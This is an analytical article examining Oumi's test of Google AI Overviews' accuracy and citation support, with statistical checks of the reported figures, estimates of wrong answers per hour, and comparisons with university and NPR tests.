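Webb also compares the two rounds using only the 158 questions for which Oumi could assess an overview both times. This comparison is fairer because the questions are the same in each round. The numbers of overviews below are calculated from his rounded percentages, so some may be off by one.

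| Result for the 158 questions | October | February | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% (82) | 38% (60) | −22 |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% (59) | 56% (89) | +30 |
| Incorrect | 11% (17) | 6% (9) | −8 |

On these questions, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. This five-point gain is close to the six-point gain in the press reports, so a different mix of questions probably doesn't explain much of the reported rise.

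Eight more overviews were correct in February than in October, but 22 fewer were both correct and fully supported. The number that were correct but not fully supported therefore rose by 30, as the middle row shows. The eight additional correct overviews could account for at most eight of those 30.

The 158 questions are those for which, in both rounds, Google showed an overview and Oumi's program found every linked passage, so they are not a random sample of SimpleQA. In February, accuracy on these questions was 94%, compared with 91% for all 1,609 overviews, a gap that could be due to chance. The share of answers that were correct and fully supported was almost the same, at 38% and 39%. In October, accuracy on the 158 questions was four points higher than on the full set, so they may have been somewhat easier than the others in that round.

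### What 37% and 56% are percentages of

Most press reports give the figures for ungrounded answers, 37% in October and 56% in February, as shares of the correct answers. In Webb's chart of the 158 questions, the same figures are shares of all 158 overviews, including the wrong ones.

As shares of the correct overviews alone, the chart's figures would be 59 of 141, or 42%, and 89 of 149, or 60%. The full February round gives different figures again:

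| Overviews that were correct but had an unsupported claim | October | February |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports, as a share of correct answers | 37% | 56% |
| 158 matched questions, as a share of all overviews | 37% | 56% |
| 158 matched questions, as a share of correct overviews | 42% | 60% |
| Full round, as a share of all overviews | Not published | 52% |
| Full round, as a share of correct overviews | Not published | 57% |

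The simplest explanation is that someone took the two figures from the matched set and mistakenly described them as shares of correct answers. In that case, the press reports combined accuracy figures for the full rounds with support figures for 158 questions. But Webb doesn't mention the match, which could be a coincidence. The full February round gives 57%, and a slightly different version of the data could easily have given 56%.

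The mistake, if there was one, has little effect on the main finding, because the ungrounded share rose by 18 or 19 points with either denominator for the matched set. Search Engine Roundtable quotes the Times as saying that more than half of the correct answers in February were ungrounded, which is true of both the matched set and the full round. The October figure is the most likely to mislead, because the share of correct answers that were ungrounded may have been 42% instead of 37%.

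### Whether chance could explain the changes

Google can give different answers to the same question seconds apart, so some verdicts would have changed between rounds even if Google had changed nothing. A tester has to work out whether the changes favor one direction more than this variation would produce.

McNemar's test, the usual method for matched questions, uses only the questions whose verdict changed, either from incorrect to correct or from correct to incorrect. If Google's accuracy had not really changed, each of these questions would be as likely to improve as to worsen, like a coin landing heads or tails. The p-value is the probability that coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the real one, in either direction.

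The number of correct answers rose by about eight, but Oumi hasn't published how many questions improved and how many worsened. If eight improved and none worsened, the p-value is the chance of eight tosses all landing the same way:

p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ = 0.008

A gain of eight can also come from 13 improvements and five setbacks, which would be weaker evidence:

| Improved | Worsened | p-value |
|---|---|---|
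| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.06 |
| 13 | 5 | 0.10 |
| 17 | 9 | 0.17 |

Researchers commonly treat a p-value below 0.05 as good evidence of a real change. The accuracy gain meets that threshold only if Google's answers got worse on no more than two questions. The last row is the extreme case, in which every question that Google got wrong in one round was right in the other.

The answers to some questions probably did get worse, because answers vary from search to search. If 13 improved and five got worse, the five-point gain would have a margin of error of about five points, so the true change could be between almost nothing and ten points.

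The full rounds offer some further evidence that accuracy improved. If Oumi graded about 425 overviews in October, a rough estimate from the number of matched questions, the six-point difference between the rounds would have a margin of error of under four points, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain it. But the mix of questions changed between the full rounds, a problem the matched set avoids. Together, the two comparisons make it likely that accuracy improved, though by how much is uncertain.

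The evidence for the fall in full support is much stronger. If an overview's result in October did not help predict its result in February, about 51 questions would have lost full support and 29 would have gained it, a net loss of 22. The p-value would be about 0.02.

That assumption is cautious, because some facts are easy to find on a single page while others need several. A question with full support in October was therefore probably more likely than others to have it in February. If so, fewer verdicts would have changed in either direction, and the same net loss would be stronger evidence. For example, if 32 questions lost full support and ten gained it, the p-value would be about 0.001.

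These calculations only address random variation. They can't show whether the new model, the linked pages or Oumi's own software caused the change.

### How a new model could raise accuracy and lower support

A model that stores more facts can answer more questions correctly and also include more information that isn't in its sources. Google probably used lighter models than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro for its overviews, but those two models' scores on SimpleQA Verified suggest that the newer generation stores more of the facts needed to answer these questions.

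Suppose the linked page gives the year a museum opened. The older model might repeat only the year, while a newer one might add the architect's name from memory. The overview would then count as ungrounded even if the name was right. The newer model might also use its memory to reject a wrong year on a linked travel blog, which would make the answer more accurate but less supported by its source.

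A tester could look for this by checking whether the unsupported claims are true. Most should be accurate if Gemini 3 was adding facts from its training data, but many should be false if it was inventing details. Oumi didn't check the truth of these claims in either round.

Gemini also affects which pages Google finds. When Google launched Gemini 3, it said the model's reasoning would let Search run more related searches for each question and find pages it had previously missed. If Gemini draws on more pages but the overview links to about the same number, a larger share of the information it uses will come from pages the overview doesn't link to.

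This would also explain both changes, because using more pages would help Gemini find the right answer but leave more of its claims without support in the links. The problem would then be how Google chooses links, which it might be able to fix without changing the model.

### Webb's suggestion about reasoning models

Webb offers a different explanation. He writes, without naming a source, that others have observed that "thinking-based models" hallucinate more often, and that something similar could be happening in AI Overviews. These models, also called reasoning models, write out intermediate steps before answering.

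There is some evidence for it. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in a test about people, compared with 16% for its older model o1. But o1 was a reasoning model too, so the result doesn't show that reasoning itself was the cause. The models in OpenAI's test also answered from memory, and the test counted false statements, while Oumi counted claims that the linked passages didn't support, though many of those claims may be true.

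The Decoder reports a contrary result. In tests by the research company Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower than that of the earlier Gemini 3. Both are reasoning models, so the result shows that hallucination rates can fall sharply from one reasoning model to the next. However, this test also did not measure whether linked pages supported the answers.

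Another weakness of Webb's suggestion is that Gemini 2.5 was already a reasoning model. If it wrote the October overviews, Google didn't switch from a model without reasoning to one with it. Google may have limited the reasoning in its custom version for Search, since overviews have to appear quickly, and then allowed more with Gemini 3, but nobody outside Google can tell. For now, the extra knowledge and the extra searches are explanations at least as plausible as Webb's.

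### What else may have changed

Longer overviews could explain most of the fall in support, even if each individual claim was as well supported as before. Among the correct overviews in the matched set, the share with full support fell from 58% to 40%. If each claim independently has a 74% chance of being supported, adding a third claim to a two-claim overview lowers its chance of full support from about 55% to about 40%.

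Webb reports about three claims per overview for February but doesn't give the October number, or the share of individual claims that the passages supported in October. That share would be the quickest test of this explanation, because it doesn't automatically fall as overviews get longer.

The links may have changed as well. If Google highlighted shorter passages in February, HallOumi++ would have had less text to search for support. An overview with the same wording and cited page as in October could then fail in February.

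Google also changed the "Show more" button on overviews, which from 27 January opened AI Mode's chat interface when tapped, according to 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026). Oumi's program pressed this button, so on a phone layout it might have recorded text from AI Mode by mistake. Rijo notes that AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and link to different pages. The change is unlikely to have affected the results, because Google's announcement described it as a mobile feature and Oumi's program probably used a desktop layout. Webb could rule it out by saying which device the program used.

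Google doesn't announce every such change. In August 2026, some desktop overviews began to appear already expanded, with a box for follow-up questions. Kerns (2026), in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*, reports that Google had not officially announced the change. Similar changes between October and February could easily have gone unnoticed.

Several other things could have affected the comparison, including changes in Oumi's own tools:

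| Possible change | How it could affect the results | What to record or check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of pages in Google Search | Gemini receives better or worse sources | Ordinary search results for each question |
| Content of the web pages | Someone corrects, adds or removes a fact | A saved copy of every cited page |
| Number and length of linked passages | Less text can support the same claims | Links per overview and words per passage |
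| Length of overviews | More claims mean more chances to fail | Claims per overview and share of claims supported |
| GPT-5 or HallOumi++ | One round gets stricter verdicts | New verdicts on both rounds from the same versions |

Model changes can overlap with ranking changes, which is a practical problem for anyone running such a test. Southern reports that Google introduced Gemini 4 Hydrogen in November 2026, two days into a core update, a broad revision of how Search ranks pages. A tester who compared October with December would have measured the effects of both changes.

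### How to separate the causes

From the data it already has, Oumi could publish how many of the 158 answers improved and how many worsened, which would determine the p-value for the change in accuracy. It could also compare accuracy on many more questions. GPT-5 didn't need the linked passages to grade an answer, so Oumi could include every question that produced a readable overview in both rounds, whatever kind of links the overviews had.

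If verdicts changed at the rate of 13 improvements and five setbacks per 158 questions, a test would need about 350 matched questions for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain.

To rule out a change in its judges, Oumi could mix the saved overviews from both rounds, remove the dates and have the same versions of GPT-5 and HallOumi++ grade them again. People should also check a sample from each round.

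New tests could show whether the results changed when the model did. A tester could ask Google the same few hundred questions every week, several times each, and record the items in the table above. A sudden jump in the last week of January would suggest that Gemini 3, or something else Google released with it, caused the change, while a gradual change from October onwards would suggest that the web pages or many small adjustments did. The tester would have to start well in advance, because Google announced the new default on the day it introduced it.

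AI Mode could serve as a comparison because it searches the same web and was already using Gemini 3 Flash by default when AI Overviews switched to Gemini 3. If the overviews changed in late January while AI Mode's answers stayed the same, a change in ranking or in the web pages would be an unlikely cause. The reverse comparison is possible for May 2026, when Google announced a new default model for AI Mode but none for AI Overviews. Neither comparison would be perfect, because Google may adjust either product without saying so.

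Outsiders can also give two Gemini models the same question and pages through Google's paid service for developers, so that any difference in how well the pages support the answers would come from the models. But that service doesn't offer the customised versions that write AI Overviews, or the software that chooses their links. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon told Ortiz that testing through the normal search page is "unfortunately, the only option", because products like this rarely give researchers more controlled access.

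Google could separate the causes with an experiment. On the same day, it could have the old and new models each answer the same questions twice, once with the pages the old system finds and once with those the new system finds. Oumi's matched set suggests that full support would be about 52% with the old model and old pages, and 38% with the new model and new pages. If the new model reached 50% with the old pages, most of the fall would come from the new pages, but if it reached only 40%, the model would be the main cause. Google would have to keep the length of the overviews and the method of choosing links the same, or vary them separately.

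## From an error rate to a number of wrong answers

The most repeated claim about the test is that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Oumi did not count those answers. According to Ortiz, the Times derived the figure from the number of searches Google handles, more than five trillion a year. The sum is short:

5 trillion searches ÷ 8,760 hours = 571 million searches an hour

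571 million × 9% = 51 million wrong answers an hour

The figure of five trillion searches a year comes from Google. *AI, personalization and the future of shopping* (Srinivasan, 2025) cites internal data from January 2025 for "more than 5 trillion", so the figure is a minimum. Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year* also mentions an estimate of 5.9 trillion, which would raise the total to 61 million wrong answers an hour.

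That uncertainty is small compared with the two unstated assumptions in the second line. One is that every search shows an AI Overview. The other is that overviews are wrong as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA's questions.

### How outlets stated the total

TechSpot gave a figure of more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or nearly a million a minute, because it rounded the error rate up to one in ten. Search Engine Land wrote "millions" a day in its summary line and "tens of millions" an hour in the article. Fifty-one million an hour is 1.2 billion a day, so the daily figure in the summary line is too low by a factor of at least a hundred. Popular Science's *Study* gives millions an hour in the headline and tens of millions in the text, and puts Google's yearly searches at four trillion in one place and five trillion in another.

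Chandler reported 616.4 million wrong answers a day, or about 26 million an hour, which is less than half of TechSpot's 57 million an hour. Chandler assumed that half of all searches show an overview, while TechSpot counted every search.

Some outlets also used stronger words than the test can support. Futurism wrote that Google had created a "misinformation crisis", and some coverage called the errors lies. Oumi measured only whether an answer matched SimpleQA's, not whether it was meant to deceive.

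### How many searches show an overview

The activation rate is the share of searches for which Google shows an overview. The best match for Oumi's February round comes from Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They tracked the everyday desktop searches of paid participants in the United States between 7 January and 10 February 2026. About 42% of the searches triggered an overview.

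Other measurements of the share of Google searches that show AI Overviews vary widely. In July 2026, the data companies Similarweb and Semrush put it at 43% and 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* gives 18% for March 2025, when overviews were less common. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found the lowest recent figure, 13.7%, for trending searches in spring 2026.

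| Activation rate | Source | Wrong overviews an hour, if 9% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Implied by most press reports | 51 million |
| 50% | Assumed by Chandler | 26 million |
| 48% | Semrush, July 2026 | 25 million |
| 43% | Similarweb, July 2026 | 22 million |
| 42% | Agarwal and Sen, January–February 2026 | 22 million |
| 18% | Pew Research Center, March 2025 | 9 million |
| 13.7% | *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, March–April 2026 | 7 million |

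The trending searches poorly represent what people type into Google overall. Sports searches made up 51% of them and produced an overview only 9.8% of the time. Across all topics, 41% of the searches were two words long, and those produced an overview 3.4% of the time.

Phrasing also affects how often an overview appears. Google showed one for 64.7% of the questions in the trending sample and only 9.5% of the other searches, but questions were less than 8% of the sample. The rate for questions ranged from 84.3% for those starting with "how" to 47.9% for those starting with "who". A larger share of questions would not by itself explain the 42% that Agarwal and Sen found, because nearly six in ten searches would have to be questions. Their participants probably also typed longer searches and searched for different things.

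For February, 42% is the most reasonable figure because it comes from real searches made in roughly the same weeks. However, it covers only American desktop users, while the five trillion searches are worldwide and include phones. At 42%, Google would show about 240 million overviews an hour, and 22 million would be wrong if Oumi's error rate applied to all of them.

### The error rate on ordinary searches

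Google's objection that SimpleQA's questions are unlike real searches matters most here, because estimating the number of wrong answers per hour requires the error rate on real searches, which nobody outside Google knows.

| Share of overviews that are wrong | Wrong overviews an hour, 13.7% activation | Wrong overviews an hour, 42% activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 million | 2.4 million |
| 3% | 2.3 million | 7.2 million |
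| 9% | 7.0 million | 22 million |
| 20% | 16 million | 48 million |

Using the higher activation rate instead of the lower one triples the total, while using an error rate of 20% instead of 1% multiplies it by twenty. Neither error rate is absurd. A low one is possible because the total counts every search, so an easy question that a million people ask counts a million times, and an obscure one about a Colombian town hardly counts.

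The error rate on real searches could also be high. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested AI summaries from the Chinese-language versions of Baidu, Bing and Sogou on yes-or-no questions from real search logs. When the summaries gave a definite answer, they were wrong between a fifth and just over a quarter of the time. The study did not test Google's summaries, and an AI model derived the reference answer to each question from a passage, so some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. Still, the result shows that real searches are not necessarily easier than a benchmark.

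Most overviews may respond to searches that aren't phrased as questions, as 64% did in the trending sample. At that sample's activation rate, Google would show about 28 million overviews an hour for questions and 50 million for other searches. If 9% of the overviews for questions were wrong, the total number of wrong overviews would be 3 million an hour if 1% of the others were wrong, and 12.5 million if 20% were. SimpleQA contains only questions, so Oumi's test can't narrow that range. It's also unclear what would count as wrong for some of the other searches, because someone who types the name of a football team may want the score, the fixtures or the club's website.

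Google could settle the matter by drawing a random sample of the overviews it has shown and paying independent researchers to check them. A sample of 1,000 would measure a 9% error rate to within about two percentage points, and searches would count in proportion to how often they produced an overview. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that Google disputed Oumi's study without publishing independently verified accuracy figures.

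### What people would have found without an overview

The Decoder objected that the test has no baseline, because it didn't measure how often people would have ended up with a wrong answer from ordinary search results. Web pages contain mistakes too, and people misread them. This objection applies even if the error rate is exactly right.

The number of wrong answers that overviews add depends on the difference between the two error rates:

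added wrong answers = overviews shown × (error rate with overviews − error rate without them)

Suppose Google shows 240 million overviews an hour and 9% leave the user with a wrong answer. If ordinary links would have left the user with a wrong answer in 5% of the same searches, overviews add about 10 million wrong answers an hour. If the rate for links would have been 12%, overviews prevent about 7 million an hour. The total number of wrong answers from overviews is about 22 million an hour in both cases, so it can't show whether the feature makes people better or worse informed.

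Liu and colleagues offer some evidence on the baseline. They simulated a "lazy" user who reads down the ordinary search results and accepts the first clear yes or no. This user was right about as often as the AI summaries that gave a definite answer. Across three search engines, three AI summaries and three language models without web access, accuracy on definite answers ranged only from 73.2% to 78.9%.

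Ordinary search results did especially badly when the correct answer was no. The lazy user was right on more than 88% of questions when the answer was yes, but on only 32% to 45% when it was no. A "diligent" user, who took the majority view of the first three clear results, did about as badly on the questions whose answer was no. A real person might notice that one page belongs to a hospital and another is selling something, but neither simulated user could.

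In an experiment reported in *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026), about a third of the people who searched with ordinary links and no AI summary also got the wrong answer. Each of the 261 participants was given one of three health questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. In the group that saw only links, 65.9% answered correctly. A second group also saw an overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer, and 43.2% of that group answered correctly.

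The gap of 23 points is strong evidence that a wrong overview misleads people, though with fewer than 90 participants in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 8 to 37 points. The number of people misled also differs from the number of wrong overviews, because some participants got the right answer despite the overview, and some who got it wrong would probably have done so with plain links. The experiment doesn't show whether overviews help or harm on balance, because no group saw a correct one.

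A tester could measure the baseline directly. Agarwal and Sen built a browser extension that removes overviews and moves the other results up, and over 95% of their participants noticed no change or weren't sure. They didn't check whether people found correct answers, but a tester could do that by using the same extension with SimpleQA questions. The tester would need about 640 answers with overviews and 640 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 14% wrong, and somewhat more if each person answered several questions. The tester should also count people who found no answer, since giving up is better than believing something false.

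A cheaper substitute would need no participants. Oumi's program could save the ordinary results from each search, and a judge model could check whether the first page with a clear answer gives the right one. This would only simulate a user, as Liu and colleagues did, but it would compare overviews and links on the same questions.

### How often people check

People rarely open the pages an AI Overview cites, so they miss some errors they would otherwise catch. Pew Research Center analyzed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a cited source on 1% of visits to search pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to search pages without an overview.

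Part of that gap could come from the kind of search, since overviews appear more often for questions, which may need only a short answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalyzed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*. They accounted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits, and still found that people clicked less when an overview appeared. They counted only the first three cited links, so the true figure for cited sources may be a little above 1%.

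Agarwal and Sen's experiment gives firmer evidence that overviews cause the drop, because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not. Among searches that triggered an overview, 72% ended without a click to an outside website when people could see the overview, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. More than half of these searches would have ended without a click anyway, so overviews are only part of the reason people don't open sources. In the survey at the end of the experiment, people without overviews rated the ease of finding information and the quality of results about the same as people with them.

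A click is a rough sign of checking. People may open a page to read more rather than to check the answer, and they can check without clicking by reading the extracts under the ordinary links or by searching again. Many searches also aren't worth checking. But Bink and colleagues asked the participants in their experiment to find a medical answer, and 36% of those who saw an overview still opened no results, compared with 15% of those who saw plain links.

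The wording of an answer may also affect whether people check it. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon told Ortiz about an experiment in which people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of a reply. When those words expressed certainty, nearly 90% relied on the reply, and when they expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves. A wrong overview worded with doubt may therefore do less harm than one worded with certainty, but Oumi's published results don't count the two separately.

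### How to word an estimate

An hourly total should be given in a conditional sentence that states its assumptions. A fair version for February 2026 would be: "If AI Overviews appeared on 42% of searches and were wrong as often as they were on a set of hard factual questions, Google showed roughly 20 million wrong answers an hour." The next sentence should say that the error rate on everyday searches is unknown. Figures such as 616.4 million a day are more precise than the inputs justify.

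If a headline has no room for conditions, The Decoder's wording, "millions an hour", is safer than "tens of millions". If overviews appear on 42% of searches, the total is above one million wrong answers an hour as long as more than about 0.4% of overviews are wrong. To reach 20 million, at least 8.3% have to be wrong, so overviews would have to be wrong at least nearly as often on ordinary searches as on SimpleQA.

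It is accurate to say that Google showed people wrong answers, but saying it misled them would require knowing how many people read the overview, believed it and would otherwise have found the right answer. For someone deciding whether to check an overview, the error rate of about one in eleven on hard factual questions is more useful than any worldwide total.

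## Why other tests of AI Overviews report different figures

In 2026, two university teams also compared AI Overviews with the pages they cite. Oumi counted 33% of claims as unsupported, compared with 11% for researchers at Washington University in St. Louis and about 43% for a team at Northwestern University.

The teams asked Google different questions, gave their judge models different amounts of text to search, and used different rules for what counts as one claim. These choices probably explain more of the difference in their figures than any change in Google's product, although outsiders can check only part of this explanation.

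### Trending searches at Washington University

Haofei Xu, Umar Iqbal and Jacob Montgomery based *Measuring Google AI Overviews* on the searches that Google lists as trending in the United States. Every day from 13 March to 21 April 2026, they collected the list in 19 categories, and a program typed each search into Google from a server in Northern Virginia. Each search started with an empty browser profile, so earlier searches could not influence the results. The 55,393 searches produced 7,583 overviews.

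Many searches trended for several days, so only 32,608 were distinct. When the researchers gave each distinct search equal weight, the share of supported claims changed by only 0.1 percentage points.

Their judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning from Elon Musk's company xAI, had two jobs. It first broke each overview into single facts. An overview about the 2026 NFL Draft, for example, became 13 claims, including one for the dates and city, one for the fact that the event lasts three days, and one each for several of the channels showing it. Grok then compared every claim with the full text of all the pages cited anywhere in the overview, and gave it one of five labels:

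| Label | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader or less exact terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | The retrieved text doesn't address the claim | 7.0% |

The first two labels count as supported. The other three make up the 11.0%: 4.1% of claims conflict with the cited pages, and 7.0% are not addressed in the text the program retrieved.

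Two graduate students checked both of Grok's tasks by hand. In 100 overviews, they found that only 24 of 1,379 claims were faulty, but that Grok had missed 273 facts, about 17% of the total. In the NFL example, it missed ESPN, the first channel the overview named. If the cited pages supported the missed facts less often than the others, the 11% figure is too low.

The students checked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 for each label, and found two that were too favorable, one labelled "clear" and one labelled "vague". If both claims were really unsupported and Grok made such mistakes at the same rate throughout, the share of unsupported claims would be about 15%. Twenty verdicts per label are too few to measure that rate well.

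The "vague" label is also lenient. One claim labeled vague gave the expected finishing time of the 2026 Oscars, but the source that mentioned that time was about the 2025 ceremony. In one example from Grok's instructions, a page that mentions "several hardware upgrades" to a phone supports the claim that the phone has a better camera. Counting every vague claim as unsupported would raise the share of unsupported claims from 11.0% to 15.4%.

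Other problems made the unsupported share too high. If the social media pages the program skipped supported every rejected claim they could have, the share would fall to about 5.3%. For weather searches, Google took temperatures and forecasts from live data, and the weather sites had often changed by the time the program saved them. Grok then rejected figures that may have been right when Google displayed them. This is the main reason only 48% of claims in the climate category counted as supported.

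Health had the highest share of supported claims, at 94.8%. After the researchers removed some searches for live information, the share was between 85.9% and 94.8% in 18 of the 19 categories.

### Health questions at Northwestern

Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with criteria that physicians wrote for grading a reply. The team kept 3,611 English conversations about questions a medical professional could answer, and submitted the users' words to Google unchanged. The resulting searches had a median length of 31 words, much longer than ordinary searches, and 1,445 of them combined several messages from the same conversation.

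The overviews were long too, at 283 words on average. Google attaches its links to a paragraph or bullet point, so the team treated each of these as one statement. The overviews contained 24,060 statements:

| Type of statement | Share of all statements |
|---|---|
| Cited, and possible to check | 50.6% |
| Factual, but with no citation | 20.8% |
| Headings and conversational text | 17.8% |
| Indeterminate, because the team could not read a cited page | 10.9% |

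The public version of HallOumi accepted 47.1% of the 12,175 statements that it could check. The team corrected this for the strictness they had found in their hand check, using Rogan and Gladen's formula:

(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

Here 0.761 is the rate at which HallOumi accepts supported statements, and 0.909 is the rate at which it rejects unsupported ones. The corrected shares are 56.7% supported and 43.3% unsupported. Because the correction relies on only 100 hand-checked statements, the true unsupported share could be from 31% to 55%.

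One unsupported statement appeared in an overview answering a parent who had asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages did.

To check whether HealthBench's long questions explained the poor result, Agnoli and colleagues repeated the analysis with single messages of 44 words or fewer. HallOumi accepted 49.9% of statements, only 2.8 points more than before. The same correction would raise that figure to about 61%, still far below Washington University's 89%.

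### What the physicians' criteria measured

The Northwestern team also graded the content of the overviews using HealthBench criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points. An answer might gain seven points for explaining that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or lose eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to apply 41,180 criteria to 3,474 overviews. In a separate sample of graded answers, its grades matched physicians' grades slightly more closely than the physicians' grades matched each other.

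The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Of the lost accuracy points, 89% were for leaving something out and only 11% were for false or misleading statements. The overviews therefore lost about five of every 100 available accuracy points for such statements, so the 54.2% score does not mean that nearly half of the medical information was wrong.

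Two other results are closer to an error rate. For 2,065 of the overviews, the physicians had named at least one specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, such as the advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2% contained at least one of the named claims. On a more general criterion, whether an answer was free of factual errors, 93.4% of the 861 overviews graded passed, but 28% of those that passed contained a claim the physicians had specifically said to avoid.

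A judge model may miss an error when asked a general question but catch it when told what to look for. Tests may therefore catch more errors if they list likely mistakes in advance, as HealthBench does, or provide a reference answer, as SimpleQA does.

Accuracy on the physicians' criteria had almost no correlation with support from the cited pages (0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Part of the reason may be that most lost points were for missing advice, which HallOumi can't detect because it only checks what the overview contains. HallOumi's mistakes would also hide a weak relationship.

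In Webb's figures from Oumi's data, claims in correct overviews had support more often than claims in wrong ones. The two results can both be right, because good sources may matter more directly for a SimpleQA answer, which is a single fact that a page either contains or doesn't, than for a long piece of medical advice.

### False stories in the NPR and NewsGuard test

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test that used misleading questions. The American radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June 2026, Kremlin-aligned accounts blamed Ukraine. The testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and every chatbot caught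 the falsehood. Overall, the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge false claims.

A good answer to a question with a false premise has to reject the premise. SimpleQA's questions normally have true premises, so Oumi's 91% figure is little evidence of how AI Overviews handle false ones. The NPR result also doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary searches, because the testers chose questions that were based on false stories. With 30 questions, a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

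### Why the unsupported shares differ

The table compares the three tests that checked overviews against their sources:

| | Oumi | Washington University | Northwestern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported share | 33% | 11% | 43% after correction, 53% before |
| Questions | Obscure facts from SimpleQA | Trending searches | Long health questions |
| Text searched for support | Linked passages | Full text of every page cited in the overview | Full text of the pages cited for that statement |
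| What counts as one claim | A sentence | A single fact | A paragraph or bullet point |
| Claims per overview | 3.0 | 12.9 | 6.9, including headings |
| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | Public HallOumi classifier, compressed |
| If a page is unreadable | Drop the whole overview | Skip the page and judge the claim anyway | Drop the statement, unless another cited page supports it |
| Factual claims with no citation | Included | Included | Left out |
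| Date of searches | February 2026 | March–April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Gemini version | Gemini 3 | Probably Gemini 3 | Not announced |

A major reason why Oumi's figure is higher than Washington University's is probably that HallOumi++ had far less text in which to find support for a claim. It had about three linked passages per overview, while Grok typically had the full text of about eight pages.

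However, Northwestern's judge also read full pages and still rejected far more claims than Grok did, possibly because it checked each claim only against the pages cited for that paragraph. If Google puts the link that supports a claim beside the wrong paragraph, Washington University's method counts the claim as supported and Northwestern's doesn't. Northwestern's method better reflects what readers find when they click the link beside a piece of advice, while Washington University's better shows whether any of the sources contain the claim.

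How a tester divides the text can matter almost as much. Suppose the cited pages support 89% of single facts, which was Grok's result, and a sentence fails if any of its facts is unsupported. If the facts are independent, 21% of two-fact sentences and 30% of three-fact sentences would fail. These lengths are realistic, since the first two sentences of the NFL overview contained two and three facts. The same overviews could therefore have an unsupported rate of 11% when tested by fact and close to Oumi's 33% when tested by sentence.

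The real effect is probably smaller, because unsupported claims tend to occur in the same overviews. If they occurred independently and every overview had 13 claims, about 22% of the overviews Washington University tested would have been fully supported, but 41.9% were.

Northwestern's test divided the text into larger statements, and a statement could pass with support for only half of its factual sentences. That should have made the overviews look better, so it doesn't explain Northwestern's high figure.

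Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Washington University's figure may be lower because it used simpler questions and a different judge. Simpler questions seem to explain only a small part of the 32-point gap between the two studies. HallOumi accepted 52.2% of statements for the health questions with the fewest grading criteria and 46.3% for those with the most, a difference of six points. The subject doesn't explain the gap either, since health was Washington University's best category. But that result comes from only 74 overviews, and trending health searches may concern stories that many sites have covered in the same terms.

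The effect of the judges' strictness is harder to separate from the effects of the tests' other differences. Grok's instructions allowed it to accept loosely supported claims, while Oumi designed HallOumi to make no assumptions. Northwestern corrected HallOumi's results to align with the judgments of its own two coders, but nobody knows whether those coders would have accepted what Grok called "vague". HallOumi++ may be stricter or more lenient than either.

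Unreadable pages can't account for the gap between the university studies. Northwestern's corrected unsupported share of 43% would fall to about 36% if the unread pages supported every statement it set aside as indeterminate, and rise to about 53% if they supported none, so it would stay well above the other study's 11%.

Northwestern also left out the 4,996 factual statements that had no citation. Counting all of them as unsupported would raise its share of unsupported statements to about 60%. That figure is too high for a comparison with Washington University, because pages cited elsewhere in the same overview may have supported some of these statements. A user looking for a source would still find no link beside the statements themselves.

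The timing of the searches explains little of the difference between Oumi's and Washington University's figures, because Google announced no new model for AI Overviews between the two sets of searches. An unannounced model change could have contributed to Northwestern's result in September.

### Which explanations outsiders can test

Both university teams published their data and code, so other researchers could change one part of a test at a time:

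| Change to test | How to do it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Full pages to linked passages | Give Grok only the passages that Google's links pointed to in the Washington University overviews | How much of Oumi's higher figure comes from reading less text |
| Single facts to sentences | Group Grok's verdicts by the sentence each fact came from | How much the definition of a claim matters |
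| HallOumi to Grok | Use Washington University's published instructions on Northwestern's statements | How much the judge matters |
| One paragraph's links to all links | Let Northwestern's judge use every page cited in an overview | How often Google puts a link in the wrong place |

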